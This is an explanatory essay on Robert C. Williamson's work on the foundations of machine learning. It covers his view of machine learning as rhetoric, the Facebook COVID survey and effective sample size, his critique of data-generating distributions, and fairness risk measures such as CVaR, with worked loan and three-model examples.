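# Robert C. Williamson on the foundations, limits and social responsibility of machine learning

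## Who Williamson is, and machine learning as a form of argument

Robert C. (Bob) Williamson is professor of Foundations of Machine Learning Systems at the University of Tübingen in Germany. In machine learning, a program works out a rule from examples instead of following one that a programmer wrote. Williamson spent most of his career on the mathematics of how well such programs can predict. More recently he has turned to what people may conclude from the predictions, and who is responsible when they act on them. He holds that data always need interpretation, that choosing a formula to score predictions is partly a choice about values, and that people remain responsible for whatever they hand over to a machine. He also claims that machine learning is a kind of rhetoric.

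### From Canberra to Tübingen

Williamson trained as an electrical engineer in Queensland. He joined the Australian National University in Canberra in 1990, the year of his doctorate, and stayed for three decades. In *BOB WILLIAMSON CV May 2020*, Williamson (2020) describes co-writing the bid for NICTA, a national research institute for information technology that grew to 700 people, and later leading its machine learning group. In 2015 he was NICTA's interim chief executive during its merger with CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and he then became chief scientist of Data61, the resulting organisation. From 2002 to 2004 he was president of the association that runs COLT, a leading conference on the theory of learning. Because he helped build the field he criticises, it is hard to attribute his criticisms to unfamiliarity with the mathematics, though they could still be wrong.

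Williamson took up a new chair at the University of Tübingen on 1 April 2021, with funding from the university's Cluster of Excellence on machine learning (University of Tübingen, *New professorship at the Department of Computer Science*, 2021). His research group there, the FMLS group, emphasizes the word "systems" because machine learning has an effect only once somebody builds it into a larger system, which includes people as well as software. A few days before the move, Williamson advertised for a postdoctoral researcher and named four topics: the limits that information theory places on learning, theories of data whose frequencies never stabilize, the mathematics of social constraints such as fairness, and ways to represent the context in which people gather data and use the results (Williamson, *Postdoc (group leader) Uni of Tübingen*, 2021).

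Much of that research has appeared in papers with co-authors. The broader case he has made alone, mainly in these pieces:

- A book chapter of 2021. Williamson (2021), in *The AI of ethics*, treats AI as an extension of human reasoning and finds the root of the harm in how people use it.
- A blog post of 15 December 2021. Williamson (2021), in *AI as Mediator*, argues that someone who adopts a decision rule and lets a machine apply it stays responsible for the result.
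- A talk in Tübingen on 12 November 2024. Williamson (2024), in *The Rhetoric of Machine Learning*, makes the case for seeing the whole field as argument.
- An essay of April 2026 with the same title. Williamson (2026), in *The rhetoric of machine learning*, calls machine learning "inherently rhetorical" and returns to a business model that the 2021 post had already named, "manipulation as a service".

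The symposium published no proceedings, but Williamson put the text of the talk online. He noted in a footnote that in a purely written work he "would probably hedge a little more on some things", a caveat that is relevant to the talk's sharper lines.

### Supervised learning in five loans

Much of what Williamson discusses is supervised learning, where the examples come with the right answers attached. A bank, say, has records of past borrowers: their income, their debts, and whether they repaid. A learning program takes these records and produces a predictor, a function that turns the details of a new applicant into a forecast, here a probability of default. To find out whether the forecasts are any good, somebody has to choose a loss function, a rule that assigns a cost to each pair of prediction and actual outcome. A common choice is the squared difference between the two, counting a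 default as 1 and a repayment as 0. Suppose the predictor meets five borrowers (with made-up numbers):

| Borrower | Predicted chance of default | What happened | Squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | repaid (0) | 0.01 |
| B | 0.2 | repaid (0) | 0.04 |
| C | 0.3 | defaulted (1) | 0.49 |
| D | 0.6 | repaid (0) | 0.36 |
| E | 0.9 | defaulted (1) | 0.01 |

The losses add up to 0.91, so the average is 0.182. Predicting the actual default rate among the five, 40%, for everyone would give an average loss of 0.24. Lower is better, so the model seems to have learned something useful.

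The loss could instead count the bank's mistakes when it turns down anyone whose predicted chance of default is above 50%. The model then gets C and D wrong. The lazy predictor never goes above 50%, so the bank would lend to everyone and be wrong about C and E. Both make two mistakes out of five, so on this loss the model is no better than the lazy predictor, although the borrowers and the forecasts are the same as before.

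Nobody much cares about these five loans, though, since they are already over. The bank wants to know about future applicants. The quantity that stands for this in the theory is the expected risk, the average loss of a predictor over a population or probability distribution:

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

Here f is the predictor, X the applicant's details, Y the outcome and ℓ the loss, and E means the average over the distribution. The bank can't compute R(f), because it doesn't know the distribution. It can compute the average loss over a sample, but it needs a reason to think the two numbers are close.

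The usual reason is the i.i.d. ("independent and identically distributed") assumption that each data point comes independently from one fixed probability distribution. In *Which Distribution Were You Sampled From?*, Höltgen and Williamson (2024) dispute the standard presumption that past and future data come from the same distribution. Suppose losses lie between 0 and 1, and the bank settled on its predictor before looking at the test cases. Under the i.i.d. assumption, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, then caps the probability that the sample average misses the expected risk by ε or more at 2·exp(−2nε²), where n is the number of cases. For five loans and a miss of 0.1, the cap is about 1.8, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1. For 1,000 loans and a miss of 0.05, it is about 0.013. So a bank with a thousand test loans can be fairly confident about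 its expected risk while knowing almost nothing about the distribution, provided the assumption holds. If its files cover only people whom a loan officer once approved, the inequality offers no guarantee about anyone else.

### The claim that machine learning is rhetoric

Williamson gave the 2024 talk at a symposium on generative AI. RHET AI, a Tübingen research centre for science communication about AI, had invited papers for the symposium on "problems of persuasion", among other topics (*Persuasive Algorithms?*, 2024). Williamson opened by mildly objecting that the algorithms were the wrong thing to focus on. He thought that even the simplest methods, not just chatbots, have a strong rhetorical component.

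Williamson uses "rhetoric" to mean argument intended to persuade, not showy or empty talk. People delegate a task to machine learning, give it data, and then let the results persuade them. A credit officer who reads "0.9" and turns down borrower E has accepted a conclusion, and somebody put together the grounds for it. Scholars had already studied science, economics and statistics as rhetoric. The abstract of the 2026 essay defines rhetoric more loosely, as "the art of persuasion". Leaving out the word "argument" may be deliberate, since targeted advertising can persuade people without giving them an argument.

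Every argument needs a starting point, which Williamson calls a fact. Following Chaïm Perelman, who wrote *The New Rhetoric* with Lucie Olbrechts-Tyteca, he defines a fact as what one chooses not to question. For Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca, a statement counts as a fact for as long as its audience agrees on it. Such a fact may well be true, but the definition concerns only its place in the argument. Williamson argues that data have that place in machine learning, where researchers download a data set and go on from there. In the table of loans, for example, two rows read "defaulted", and a reader could easily finish the arithmetic without asking whether that means one missed payment or six.

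He adds that many developers of large language models (programs that learn to predict text) don't even declare their data. His example is Meta's Llama, which he connects with "the pile", in his words "an unspecified collection of pirated texts". The Pile did contain pirated books, but its makers at EleutherAI published a list of its 22 components, and Meta's paper on the first Llama model also listed its sources. The complaint about undeclared data fits many later models better.

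From the fact onwards an argument moves by steps, and each step needs a warrant, which is what entitles someone to move from evidence to a conclusion. (Stephen Toulmin had given the word roughly this sense in *The Uses of Argument* in 1958.) Williamson pictures an argument as a chain of claims, or more generally a web, and he complains that machine learning researchers look only at the last link. They run a method on a benchmark, a fixed data set and score for comparing methods, and treat the score as the "sole, and inadequate warrant". For the five loans, the whole chain might go something like this:

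1. The bank's records are accurate, and "default" is the right thing to record.
2. These borrowers are a fair guide to the people who will apply next.
3. The squared difference is a sensible cost for a wrong forecast.
4. The average is a sensible way to combine the costs.
5. The model's average, 0.182, is lower than that of its rivals.
6. So the bank should rely on the model when the next applicant comes in.

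A leaderboard, which publicly ranks methods by score, covers step 5. Williamson wants warrants for the whole argument, and he thinks people who use machine learning rarely examine the move from a group average to one individual, which is implicit in step 6.

*Optimization Is Not All You Need* (2026) reaches a similar view of benchmarks through the history of institutions. It treats them as an example of what Michael Power called rituals of verification, routines that assure stakeholders that somebody is in control. The paper traces benchmarking in machine learning to government funders who, after an early slump in AI research, wanted to know what their grants had bought. It also reports a 2021 finding by Koch and colleagues that more than half of data set uses in the field trace back to twelve institutions. This gives Williamson some support, since it suggests why a score might satisfy people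 whether or not it is a good warrant, and it means that the field's "facts" come from rather few sources. It doesn't show that the scores are bad, because a test that began as a way to audit grants can still measure something real.

Williamson thinks machine learning shares a rhetorical style with law, in which people argue while denying that they are doing so. He calls this style "anti-rhetoric", citing a 1990 article by the legal scholar Gerald Wetlaufer. Machine learning researchers describe their work as "data-driven" and "objective", and say that it reveals the "intrinsic structure of the data". Williamson thinks there is no such structure, because data are always the result of a chain of operations, and without knowing those operations one has only a string of bits. The denial probably makes the argument more persuasive, because readers who believe that nobody is trying to persuade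 them have less reason to ask for a warrant.

Williamson uses the classical term enthymeme for an argument whose major premise stays implicit. In machine learning, the premise he has in mind is that data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), which he considers false for much of the data in use. He also compares the field's faith in methods to that of the logical positivists, who he jokes have largely gone from philosophy because they now work for machine learning companies. As he tells it, these early twentieth-century philosophers hoped for an unbiased procedure for finding the truth.

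This is quite a sweeping description of a very large field. In the talk, Williamson supports it mostly by inviting people to search for the phrases online and see how common they are. They do seem to be common. But some researchers who write "intrinsic structure" may just mean a pattern that recurs in fresh samples, and they could accept most of what Williamson says about where data come from.

### Whether this makes results a matter of opinion

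One worry about treating machine learning as argument is that people could dismiss any finding they dislike as rhetoric, and that the lab with the most persuasive speakers would have the best results. Prediction seems especially hard to treat this way, because a forecast succeeds when the predicted event happens, while a legal brief only has to persuade the judge. Persuasion can't change the fact that Borrower E defaulted, for example.

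Williamson instead argues that if machine learning is rhetoric, people should take care that its arguments and warrants are solid along the whole chain. He wants them to keep a record of how they produced their data, document what kind of randomness they are assuming, and supply models with data sheets and manuals, as engineers do for components. These requests make sense only if some warrants are better than others. Above all, he asks for room for disagreement, so that machine learning becomes "controvertible", as good arguments are, meaning that an opponent can examine the premises and dispute them.

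The loan example shows roughly where opinion comes in. Given the five outcomes and the squared loss, the average loss is 0.182, and anyone who gets 0.3 has miscalculated. Steps 1 to 4 are open to argument, and so is whether they justify step 6. The choice of loss alone determined whether the model beat having no model. Outcomes also become weaker evidence once people act on the forecasts. If the bank turns E down, E has no loan to default on, so the forecast of 0.9 is never tested.

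Careful statisticians already tell students to state their assumptions and find out where the data came from. The word "rhetoric" probably mainly adds attention to the audience, including which premises readers accept without question and which phrases encourage them to do so. That seems useful, but it is less than the slogan suggests, and someone could follow all of Williamson's practical advice without accepting the slogan.

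A harder problem is that an argument can persuade people without giving them a good warrant for its conclusion. In his talk, Williamson asks for arguments that are "adequately" sound and valid but gives no general test of adequacy, so two people could agree with all of it and still disagree about whether a particular benchmark is good enough. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) have started on that question. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* sets out assumptions under which a benchmark result can support a scientific claim, and shows how researchers might justify them in three cases: ImageNet in computer vision, WeatherBench in meteorology, and Fragile Families in social science. On this account, a score can be a good warrant once someone has defended the assumptions behind it. That is a milder judgment than "inadequate", though it may be close to what Williamson would say with a little more hedging.

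## What a data set can and cannot support

Williamson thinks the phrase "data set" encourages people to leave their data unquestioned, because a set is a thing, and people tend to treat a thing they can download as finished. In his 2024 talk, he argued that data are a process rather than a thing. He had already drawn the same contrast in the title of *Process and Purpose, Not Thing and Technique*, a 2020 article in the *Harvard Data Science Review* about how to pose research challenges in data science.

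### Data as a process

Before anyone downloads a data set, somebody has decided what to measure and which categories to use, found some cases and missed others, and cleaned up the results. Without a record of that process, nobody can tell what the bits in the file stand for. The eight bits 01000001, for instance, stand for the number 65 under one common convention and the letter A under another, and nobody can tell which from the bits alone. Williamson therefore asks for records of how people produced their data. He also likes the word "capta", things taken, as a replacement for "data", which literally means things given.

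Taken literally, the slogan that data have no "intrinsic structure" is too strong. A file that alternates 0 and 1 a million times has a pattern no matter who made it, and any compression program will find it. But the pattern could come from a blinking lamp or a broken sensor. The slogan is easier to defend if it means that people must know something about how a file was produced before they can use its patterns to draw conclusions about the world. Williamson probably means this, since he complains that nobody can build a persuasive argument on bare bits.

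Mel Andrews, who writes on the philosophy of science, reaches a similar conclusion without using rhetoric. In *The Immortal Science of ML*, Andrews (2025) attacks the "theory-free ideal", the belief that science should keep theory out of its handling of data as far as possible. "Theory" here means any prior idea of what one is studying. The argument, which goes back to David Hume, is that past observations alone never justify a general conclusion, and that even counting several observations as cases of the same thing requires a concept of that thing. Machine learning generalises from examples, so it needs prior ideas too.

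Andrews also appeals to the "no free lunch" theorems, which say roughly that no learning method beats the others across all possible worlds. Suppose someone sees 0, 1, 0, 1 and has to guess the next digit. If every five-digit string of 0s and 1s is equally likely, the two that fit, 01010 and 01011, are equally likely too, so no rule for guessing does better than a coin flip. To prefer 0, one has to assume that patterns tend to continue.

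One of Andrews's cases bears directly on "intrinsic structure". Biologists measure the activity of thousands of genes in each of many cells, then use software to reduce the results to a two-dimensional picture, where the cells often form clusters. Supporters like the method because it seems to need so little human input. Tara Chari and Lior Pachter tried it on a shape they already knew. Nobody could have recovered the shape from the picture, which also contained groupings that weren't in the original. A biologist who called those groupings the structure of the data would have been wrong, because the software produced them.

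Andrews contrasts this with AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Its designers gave it alignments of evolutionarily related proteins and wrote loss functions that penalised implausible chemical bonds. Two hand-picked cases can't show that more theory generally makes for better science. And if "theory" is defined this broadly, it's hard to see what could count as theory-free. The gene example still supports Williamson well, because Chari and Pachter knew the right answer in advance.

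### 250,000 respondents and a random sample of ten

Williamson's example is a 2021 survey about COVID-19 vaccines, run through Facebook. It had 250,000 respondents, but Williamson says it was as informative as a random sample of 10. Jesus College, Oxford, made the same comparison when it announced the paper the figure came from.

That paper, *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021), compared survey estimates of the share of adults who had received a first dose with official figures. (Williamson calls it a study of vaccine hesitancy, but the comparison with 10 people concerns uptake.) By the end of May the Facebook survey's estimate was 70%, according to Harvard Gazette's *Vaccination surveys fell victim to big data paradox Harvard researchers say* (2021), while the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported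 53%. A Census Bureau survey was 14 points too high. The usual margin of error for a random sample of 250,000 is about 0.2 points, so the Facebook survey looked extremely precise, but its error was more than eighty times that margin.

Xiao-Li Meng, a Harvard statistician and one of the paper's authors, has a formula for how large a random sample would be about as accurate:

effective size ≈ [f/(1−f)] / ρ²

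Here f is the share of the population in the survey, and ρ is the correlation across the whole population between responding and the answer. The United States has about 255 million adults, so f is about 0.00098. If ρ is 0.01, the effective size is 0.00098/0.0001, or about 10.

One can check ρ against the actual error. In Meng's analysis, the error equals ρ × √((1−f)/f) × σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the answer in the population, about 0.5 here. An error of 0.17, or 17 points, gives a ρ of about 0.011 and an effective sample size of about 9. A random sample of ten people would typically be off by about 16 points, so the comparison is fair.

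The correlation of 0.01 is small because almost nobody in the country responded, but it reflects a large bias. If 70% of the 250,000 respondents were vaccinated, ignoring any weighting of the answers, then about 13 in every 10,000 vaccinated adults took part, compared with about 6 in every 10,000 unvaccinated adults. Vaccinated adults were therefore about twice as likely to respond. Collecting more answers in the same way would barely have helped. At ρ = 0.01, it would take about 23 million respondents to match a random sample of 1,000.

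The effective size depends on the question, though, and the same data can be much better for answering a different one. Alex Reinhart and Ryan Tibshirani, from the Carnegie Mellon group that ran the survey with Facebook, replied that they had designed it to follow trends and compare places. If the bias stays about the same from week to week, it mostly cancels out in the difference between two weeks' figures. Williamson's line is right about how many people had a vaccine dose, but it would be wrong to say the whole survey was worth ten interviews.

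### Finite populations instead of distributions

The survey's error was in generalising from the people who answered to everyone else. Machine learning theory usually handles that step with the i.i.d. assumption, under which one "data-generating distribution" produces both past and future cases. In *The Costs of Pretending That There Are Data-Generating Probability Distributions* (a revised and retitled version of *Which Distribution Were You Sampled From?*), Höltgen and Williamson (2024) argue that no such distribution exists for predictions about people. They accept it as a useful idealisation for roulette wheels and other very stable settings.

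Their credit example shows why. Suppose that among millions of borrowers, only three share a certain very high income and otherwise favourable details, and two of them defaulted. Two thirds is an unreliable estimate of the true probability of default for such people, since it would drop to a half if a fourth borrowed and repaid. A bank would be foolish to refuse the next such applicant on that basis. It wants a general pattern, such as that people with higher incomes default less often, and the ratio among three people doesn't provide one.

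The supposed true distribution also depends on which years are included. Höltgen and Williamson trained models to predict income from US census data, some on 2017 alone and others on 2014 to 2017, and tested them on 2018. Accuracy was nearly the same, but for about 10% of people, the predictions of their tuned models differed by at least 10%. If each person had one true probability, the two models couldn't both be right about these people, and we couldn't tell from the accuracy scores which was wrong.

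They propose starting from a finite population of actual people. Take a town of 50,000 in which some fixed share of residents have a loan. A researcher picks 400 residents by lottery and asks them. Hoeffding's inequality, which also holds when no one can be picked twice, caps the chance that the sample rate is off by more than 0.1 at 2·exp(−2 × 400 × 0.1²), or about 0.0007. Nothing about the residents has to be random for this, because the randomness comes from the lottery. Of all the possible groups of 400, at most 7 in 10,000 give a rate that far off, and the lottery makes every group equally likely.

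Learning is harder than estimating one rate, because the program chooses its predictor after seeing the data and may choose one that fits by luck. So the bound has to cover every candidate predictor at once. Höltgen and Williamson adapt a classic theorem of Vladimir Vapnik for this. From a set of l + k cases, with k at least as large as l, draw l for training. The share of possible draws in which some candidate's error rate on the other k cases differs from its training error by more than ε is below

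9 · (2l)^h / h! · exp(−ε²l/4)

where h, the VC dimension, measures how flexible the family of candidates is. (The theorem also requires l to be larger than 2/ε.) For straight lines that divide points on a plane into two classes, h is 3. With 15,000 training cases and ε = 0.1, the bound is about 0.002. With 10,000 it is above 1 and therefore useless. The theorem is about counting possible draws, and it needs no data-generating distribution.

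This doesn't make convenience samples reliable. By Hoeffding's inequality, fewer than one in 10^6,000 of the possible groups of 250,000 American adults would miss the vaccination rate by 17 percentage points. The Facebook survey still got one of those groups because its respondents weren't chosen at random. The paper notes that treating all draws as equally likely is an additional assumption.

### An idealisation, and the problem of the future

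Höltgen and Williamson argue that using the distribution does damage when the predictions concern people, even if statisticians accept that it is a fiction, much as engineers do with frictionless surfaces. Austria's public employment service, for example, defended a model for allocating job training by saying that the model stayed as close as possible to jobseekers' "real chances". If such chances exist for the model to approximate, the designers' choices about data and features seem to need less defending. Höltgen and Williamson also cite research on credit default, rearrest and medical diagnosis in which models with nearly the best possible average loss commonly disagreed about individuals by 20 to 40 percentage points.

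That reply is a good argument against misreading the idealisation, but a weaker one against using it. A researcher can assume a distribution for a calculation without believing that every jobseeker has a true chance of finding work. Williamson does something similar in *Corruptions of Supervised Learning Problems*, a 2024 paper with Laura Iacovissi and Nan Lu that models damaged data as changes to probability distributions. The reply is strongest when an agency or company justifies a decision about someone by citing that person's "true chance".

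The other difficulty is that people mostly want predictions about the future, and a finite population doesn't by itself justify any. *Leveraging Machine Learning for Official Statistics* (2024) gives the example, named after the statistician W. Edwards Deming, of a machine that makes bolts. One can find out how many bolts in a particular box are defective by counting them. Asking how many defective bolts the machine makes on average assumes that a random process lies behind each bolt. A bank's question about next year's applicants is closer to the question about the machine.

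The bank could count next year's applicants among the k remaining cases in the population. But the theorem would then apply to training sets drawn at random from past and future applicants together, and nobody can draw from people who haven't applied yet. Höltgen and Williamson concede that without some assumption about the future, one can't say how good predictions will be in absolute terms.

The assumption of a fixed distribution has the same gap but makes it easier to overlook. If it reasoned about finite populations instead, the bank would have to say something like "our error rate on next year's applicants will be within two points of this year's", which it could check a year later. Such predictions can be wrong. When Höltgen and Williamson trained income models on data from 2014, the models did worse in each later year.

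### What a benchmark score leaves out

Many benchmarks have the same weakness as the Facebook survey. Williamson complains that researchers presume a benchmark is representative, although it's often a convenience sample. They then use methods that assume the data have certain properties, with little or no effort to show that they do. A team with 10,000 test cases can report a tiny margin of error on its score, but that margin is valid only if the cases were drawn roughly at random.

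He also objects that researchers usually judge methods by predictive accuracy alone, and that a benchmark reduces everything to one number. This can hide differences between models. The income models, for example, would score about the same on a leaderboard but disagree noticeably about one person in ten.

Williamson wants the field to move on from benchmarks and pay more attention to what people do with the methods. He supports this by citing Rob Holte, a computer scientist who found decades ago that very simple methods did about as well as complex ones. But Holte measured accuracy on commonly used data sets, so his finding was itself a benchmark result, and it weakened the claims made for more complex methods. Benchmarks also give outsiders an easy way to dispute what a lab says about its model, and Williamson wants more room for disagreement. His criticism seems strongest against people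 who look only at the score.

### Language models as a "cliché generator"

Williamson is harshest about large language models. Following the computer scientist Tom Dietterich, he describes such a model as a statistical model of a knowledge base, not a knowledge base itself. It produces text by sampling from a probability distribution learned from other text. Williamson says that after countless billions of dollars "we have built a cliché generator", which offers almost no warrants. He compares it to a library of loose pages from a recycling plant, all stirred together.

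His case against data-generating distributions supports this only to a limited extent. Höltgen and Williamson say in a footnote that not all their arguments extend to language modelling, because many languages may be stable enough that assuming such a distribution is harmless.

The description claims both that the models can only produce what is already common and that nobody can trace an answer back to good grounds. These claims need separate tests, because a model could be original but untraceable, or unoriginal but fully documented.

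The claim about ability is false of the models of 2026, which can produce more than clichés. In *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (December 2026), the mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras reported on a five-page paper that Anthropic had posted on 2 December, signed by its model Claude. The paper settles a decades-old question about bounded linear operators, which are, roughly, well-behaved ways of transforming the points of a space. The question is whether every such operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space (an extension of ordinary geometry to infinitely many dimensions) maps some closed subspace into itself, other than the whole space and the one that contains only zero. The paper proves that the answer is no by building a counterexample. According to the report, an internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers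 confirmed it, and computer proof checkers accepted a formal version.

Williamson was speaking in 2024, when the models were much weaker, but even then the fact that a model samples from a distribution didn't imply that it produces clichés. A probability distribution over texts gives some probability to proofs that nobody has written yet, and further training can make correct steps more likely than familiar ones. Showing that a model produces clichés requires evidence about its particular distribution.

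He also helped to measure a different limit, on how well models can predict what people will write. In *Limits to Predicting Online Speech Using Large Language Models*, another 2024 paper in the *Publications* list, Mina Remeli, Moritz Hardt and Williamson tested how well three models could predict 6.25 million posts by more than five thousand users of X and their peers. Predictability was low, about the same as for financial news without context. This result is not evidence of how original a model's own writing can be.

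The claim about provenance has held up better, but formal proofs are an important exception. A proof checker tests whether each step of a formal proof follows from the axioms and the earlier steps. Its result doesn't depend on whether the proof came from Claude, a professor or a random process. People still have to trust the checker and make sure that the formal statement matches the question they care about, but they don't need to know anything about the training data. So a conclusion can be very well justified even when nobody can trace where the idea came from.

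Most answers from language models have no warrant of that kind. Computer code is somewhere in between, because programmers can test it, but tests catch only the mistakes somebody thought to test for. If a patient asks whether two drugs are safe together and the model answers "yes", there is no proof to check. The patient could look for a medical source or rely on the model's record on similar questions. To use that record, though, somebody has to say how they chose the questions and whether this patient's question is really like them.

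## Value choices in loss functions, risk measures and fairness definitions

Even with good data about the right people, someone has to decide what counts as a bad prediction. In slides from 2019, Williamson described a loss function as an "outcome contingent utility". A utility measures how much somebody values a result, and a loss is a utility with the sign reversed. Using the expected risk, or average loss, is a separate choice, because averaging is only one way to combine different people's losses.

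### How bad each error is

A bank usually loses more on a default than it earns on a good loan. Suppose lending to someone who defaults costs it 5 units, and turning away someone who would have repaid costs it 1. If the chance of default is p, lending costs 5p on average and refusing costs 1 − p, so the bank should lend only when p is below 1/6. If the two costs were equal, the cut-off would be 1/2. Of the five borrowers in the first example, the bank would lend to A, B and C with a cut-off of 1/2, but only to A with a cut-off of 1/6.

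These are also the bank's own costs. Borrower B would have repaid, and might need the loan for a car to get to work, but the bank's loss function leaves that out. In cases like this, it's hard to deny that choosing a loss function is partly a value judgment.

The choice of loss function matters less in some other cases. Statisticians call a loss "proper" if forecasting the true frequency minimises it on average. The squared loss is one of many proper losses, and a program that could learn the exact frequencies would make the same forecasts under all the usual ones. Real programs can't learn them exactly, so the loss affects which mistakes they make. Even a lender with perfect forecasts would need to weigh the costs of wrong decisions when choosing whom to lend to.

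### Seven rules for combining losses

*Fairness Risk Measures* (Williamson and Menon, 2019) examines how to combine losses. Williamson and Menon divide people by a protected attribute such as sex and calculate each group's average loss. They treat these averages as a random variable Z, the average loss of a group picked with probability proportional to its size. Ordinary learning minimises the mean, E(Z). They call a predictor perfectly fair if every group has the same average loss, so that Z is constant.

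Learned predictors rarely achieve that, so they replace the average with a risk measure R(Z) that also penalises differences between groups. They took the idea from finance, where R would summarise the possible losses on an investment. They ask R to satisfy seven axioms:

| Axiom | Requirement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Convexity | R((1−λ)Z + λZ′) ≤ (1−λ)R(Z) + λR(Z′) for λ between 0 and 1 | Splitting people into finer groups shouldn't lower the score by itself |
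| Positive homogeneity | R(0) = 0, and R(λZ) = λR(Z) for λ > 0 | The units of loss shouldn't affect which predictor wins |
| Monotonicity | R(Z) ≤ R(Z′) if no group loses more under Z | Lowering every group's loss shouldn't make the score worse |
| Lower semicontinuity | The set of Z with R(Z) ≤ c is closed | This avoids technical trouble with limits |
| Translation invariance | R(Z + c) = R(Z) + c | Adding the same loss for everyone leaves unfairness unchanged |
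| Aversity | R(Z) > E(Z) unless Z is constant | Unequal losses should cost something |
| Law invariance | R(Z) = R(Z′) if Z and Z′ have the same distribution | It shouldn't matter which group has which loss |

The plain average satisfies every condition except aversity. Any measure that satisfies all seven equals the average plus a penalty for deviation from it. Many measures do, and Williamson and Menon don't claim that these are the only legitimate ones.

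Law invariance is probably the most contestable axiom. It means that if two groups are the same size, R gives the same score whichever has the higher loss, even if one has faced discrimination for generations. Williamson and Menon call this "clearly a desirable attribute", but someone who thinks past injustice matters might disagree. Williamson and Menon do allow users to give some groups extra weight, which would be one way to account for past injustice.

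Their definition of perfect fairness also depends heavily on the loss. Suppose a bank makes ten mistakes per hundred applicants in each of two groups. In one group it refuses ten people who would have repaid, and in the other it lends to ten who default. If the loss is 1 for either mistake, the groups' losses are equal and the bank counts as perfectly fair. Williamson and Menon say the loss should ideally capture everything about the problem apart from fairness, so whoever chooses it has a lot to get right.

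### The average loss of the worst-off

Their main example is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss over the worst-off share of cases. The user picks a number α between 0 and 1, and the worst-off share is 1 − α. (Two formulas in the paper average over the worst share α instead, which contradicts the definition.) To compute it, they use a formula that Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stan Uryasev published in 2000:

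CVaR_α(Z) = min over t of { t + E[(Z − t)+] / (1 − α) }

Here (Z − t)+ is the amount by which Z exceeds t, or zero if it doesn't. A small increase in t raises the first term by the same amount and lowers the second by that amount times P(Z > t)/(1 − α). The two effects balance when a share 1 − α of the population has a loss above t, so the best t is the cut-off for that worst-off share. The second term is then the group's average excess over t, and adding t gives its average loss.

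To train a fair predictor, a program minimises this expression over t and the predictor f together:

min over f and t of { t + E[(L(f) − t)+] / (1 − α) }

where L(f) is the random variable of group losses under f. If each group's loss is a convex function of the predictor's parameters, roughly meaning bowl-shaped, then so is the whole objective. The program therefore can't get stuck in a dip that isn't the lowest point.

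### Three models and no neutral winner

Suppose there are three groups of equal size and three models to choose from:

| Model | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Average | CVaR at α = 0.5 | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.237 | 0.24 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

A is better on average, and B is better in the worst case. For α up to 1/3, CVaR leaves out only part of the best-off group, so it is (0.20 − 0.10α)/(1 − α) for A and (0.23 − 0.22α)/(1 − α) for B. The two are equal at α = 0.25, with A better below that value and B better above it.

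The mathematics doesn't determine whether α should be above or below 0.25. As α approaches 0, CVaR becomes the average loss, which Williamson and Menon connect with the economist John Harsanyi's impartial observer. As α approaches 1, it becomes the loss of the worst-off group, in line with the philosopher John Rawls's maximin principle. They cite a survey in which people's attitudes best matched a position between the two. That is some reason to avoid the extremes, but it doesn't determine a value for α, and people's attitudes alone can't show what is fair. Rawls was writing about the basic institutions of a society, so a bank could accept his theory without setting α near 1.

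The value of α also means little without knowing how the groups are weighted. If group 3 were a tenth of the population and the other two split the rest equally, the ranking of A and B would change at about 0.78 instead of 0.25. A bank using α = 0.5 would then favour A, whereas it would favour B in the original population.

Model C shows what can go wrong with measuring fairness by gaps alone. Its groups all have the same loss, so a penalty on gaps prefers it to A, although C is worse for groups 1 and 2 and no better for group 3. Adding the average doesn't always help. A's group losses have a standard deviation of about 0.14, so a score of "average plus twice the standard deviation" gives A 0.48 and C 0.40, and C still wins. (Williamson and Menon say that scores of this kind fail convexity. In fact they are convex, and the axiom they can fail is monotonicity.)

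CVaR never ranks C above A, because it satisfies monotonicity. But from α = 2/3 upwards it depends only on group 3's loss, so the two tie at 0.40. *Minimax Pareto Fairness* (2020) proposes a criterion that would break the tie by ruling out C whenever A is available. It requires the lowest possible loss for the worst-off group and also Pareto efficiency, which means that no available model is better for one group without being worse for another.

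### Experiments and later work

Williamson and Menon tested CVaR on a synthetic data set and on UCI Adult, census records used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Each data set had two groups, which in Adult were men and women. They trained linear predictors with α from 0.1 to 0.9 on 100 random splits of the data, using 80% for training and 20% for testing. As α rose, the gap between the groups' losses shrank and their average loss grew. They reported these results only in graphs. They compared CVaR with two other methods on only one split, where it did relatively well.

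Two groups are a weak test of α, though. The formula for samples gives every group the same weight, so with two groups and α at 0.5 or above, the worst-off share lies entirely inside one group. Every setting from 0.5 to 0.9 therefore has the same objective of minimising the worse-off group's loss.

*Risk Measures and Upper Probabilities* (2024), by Christian Fröhlich and Williamson, connects a wider family of risk measures with upper probabilities. An upper probability is the highest probability that any distribution in a given set assigns to an event. This connection gives another way to interpret α. With three equal groups and α = 0.5, CVaR is the highest average obtainable by reweighting the groups when no group may have a weight above 2/3. For model A, this puts a weight of 2/3 on group 3 and a total of 1/3 on the other two, which gives 0.30, as in the table. Someone who is unsure how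 large the groups will be among future applicants might therefore choose a higher α without holding any view about justice.

Dentcheva and Tian (2026), in *Fairness in Multi-Class Multi-Group Classification Problems via Contextual Coherent Risk Measures*, extended the approach to more groups and more kinds of outcome. Instead of CVaR, their experiments use the average plus κ times the average amount by which groups exceed it, where κ is between 0 and 1. Of the three models above, A scores best on this measure when κ is below about 0.47 and B when it is higher, so the user still has to choose κ.

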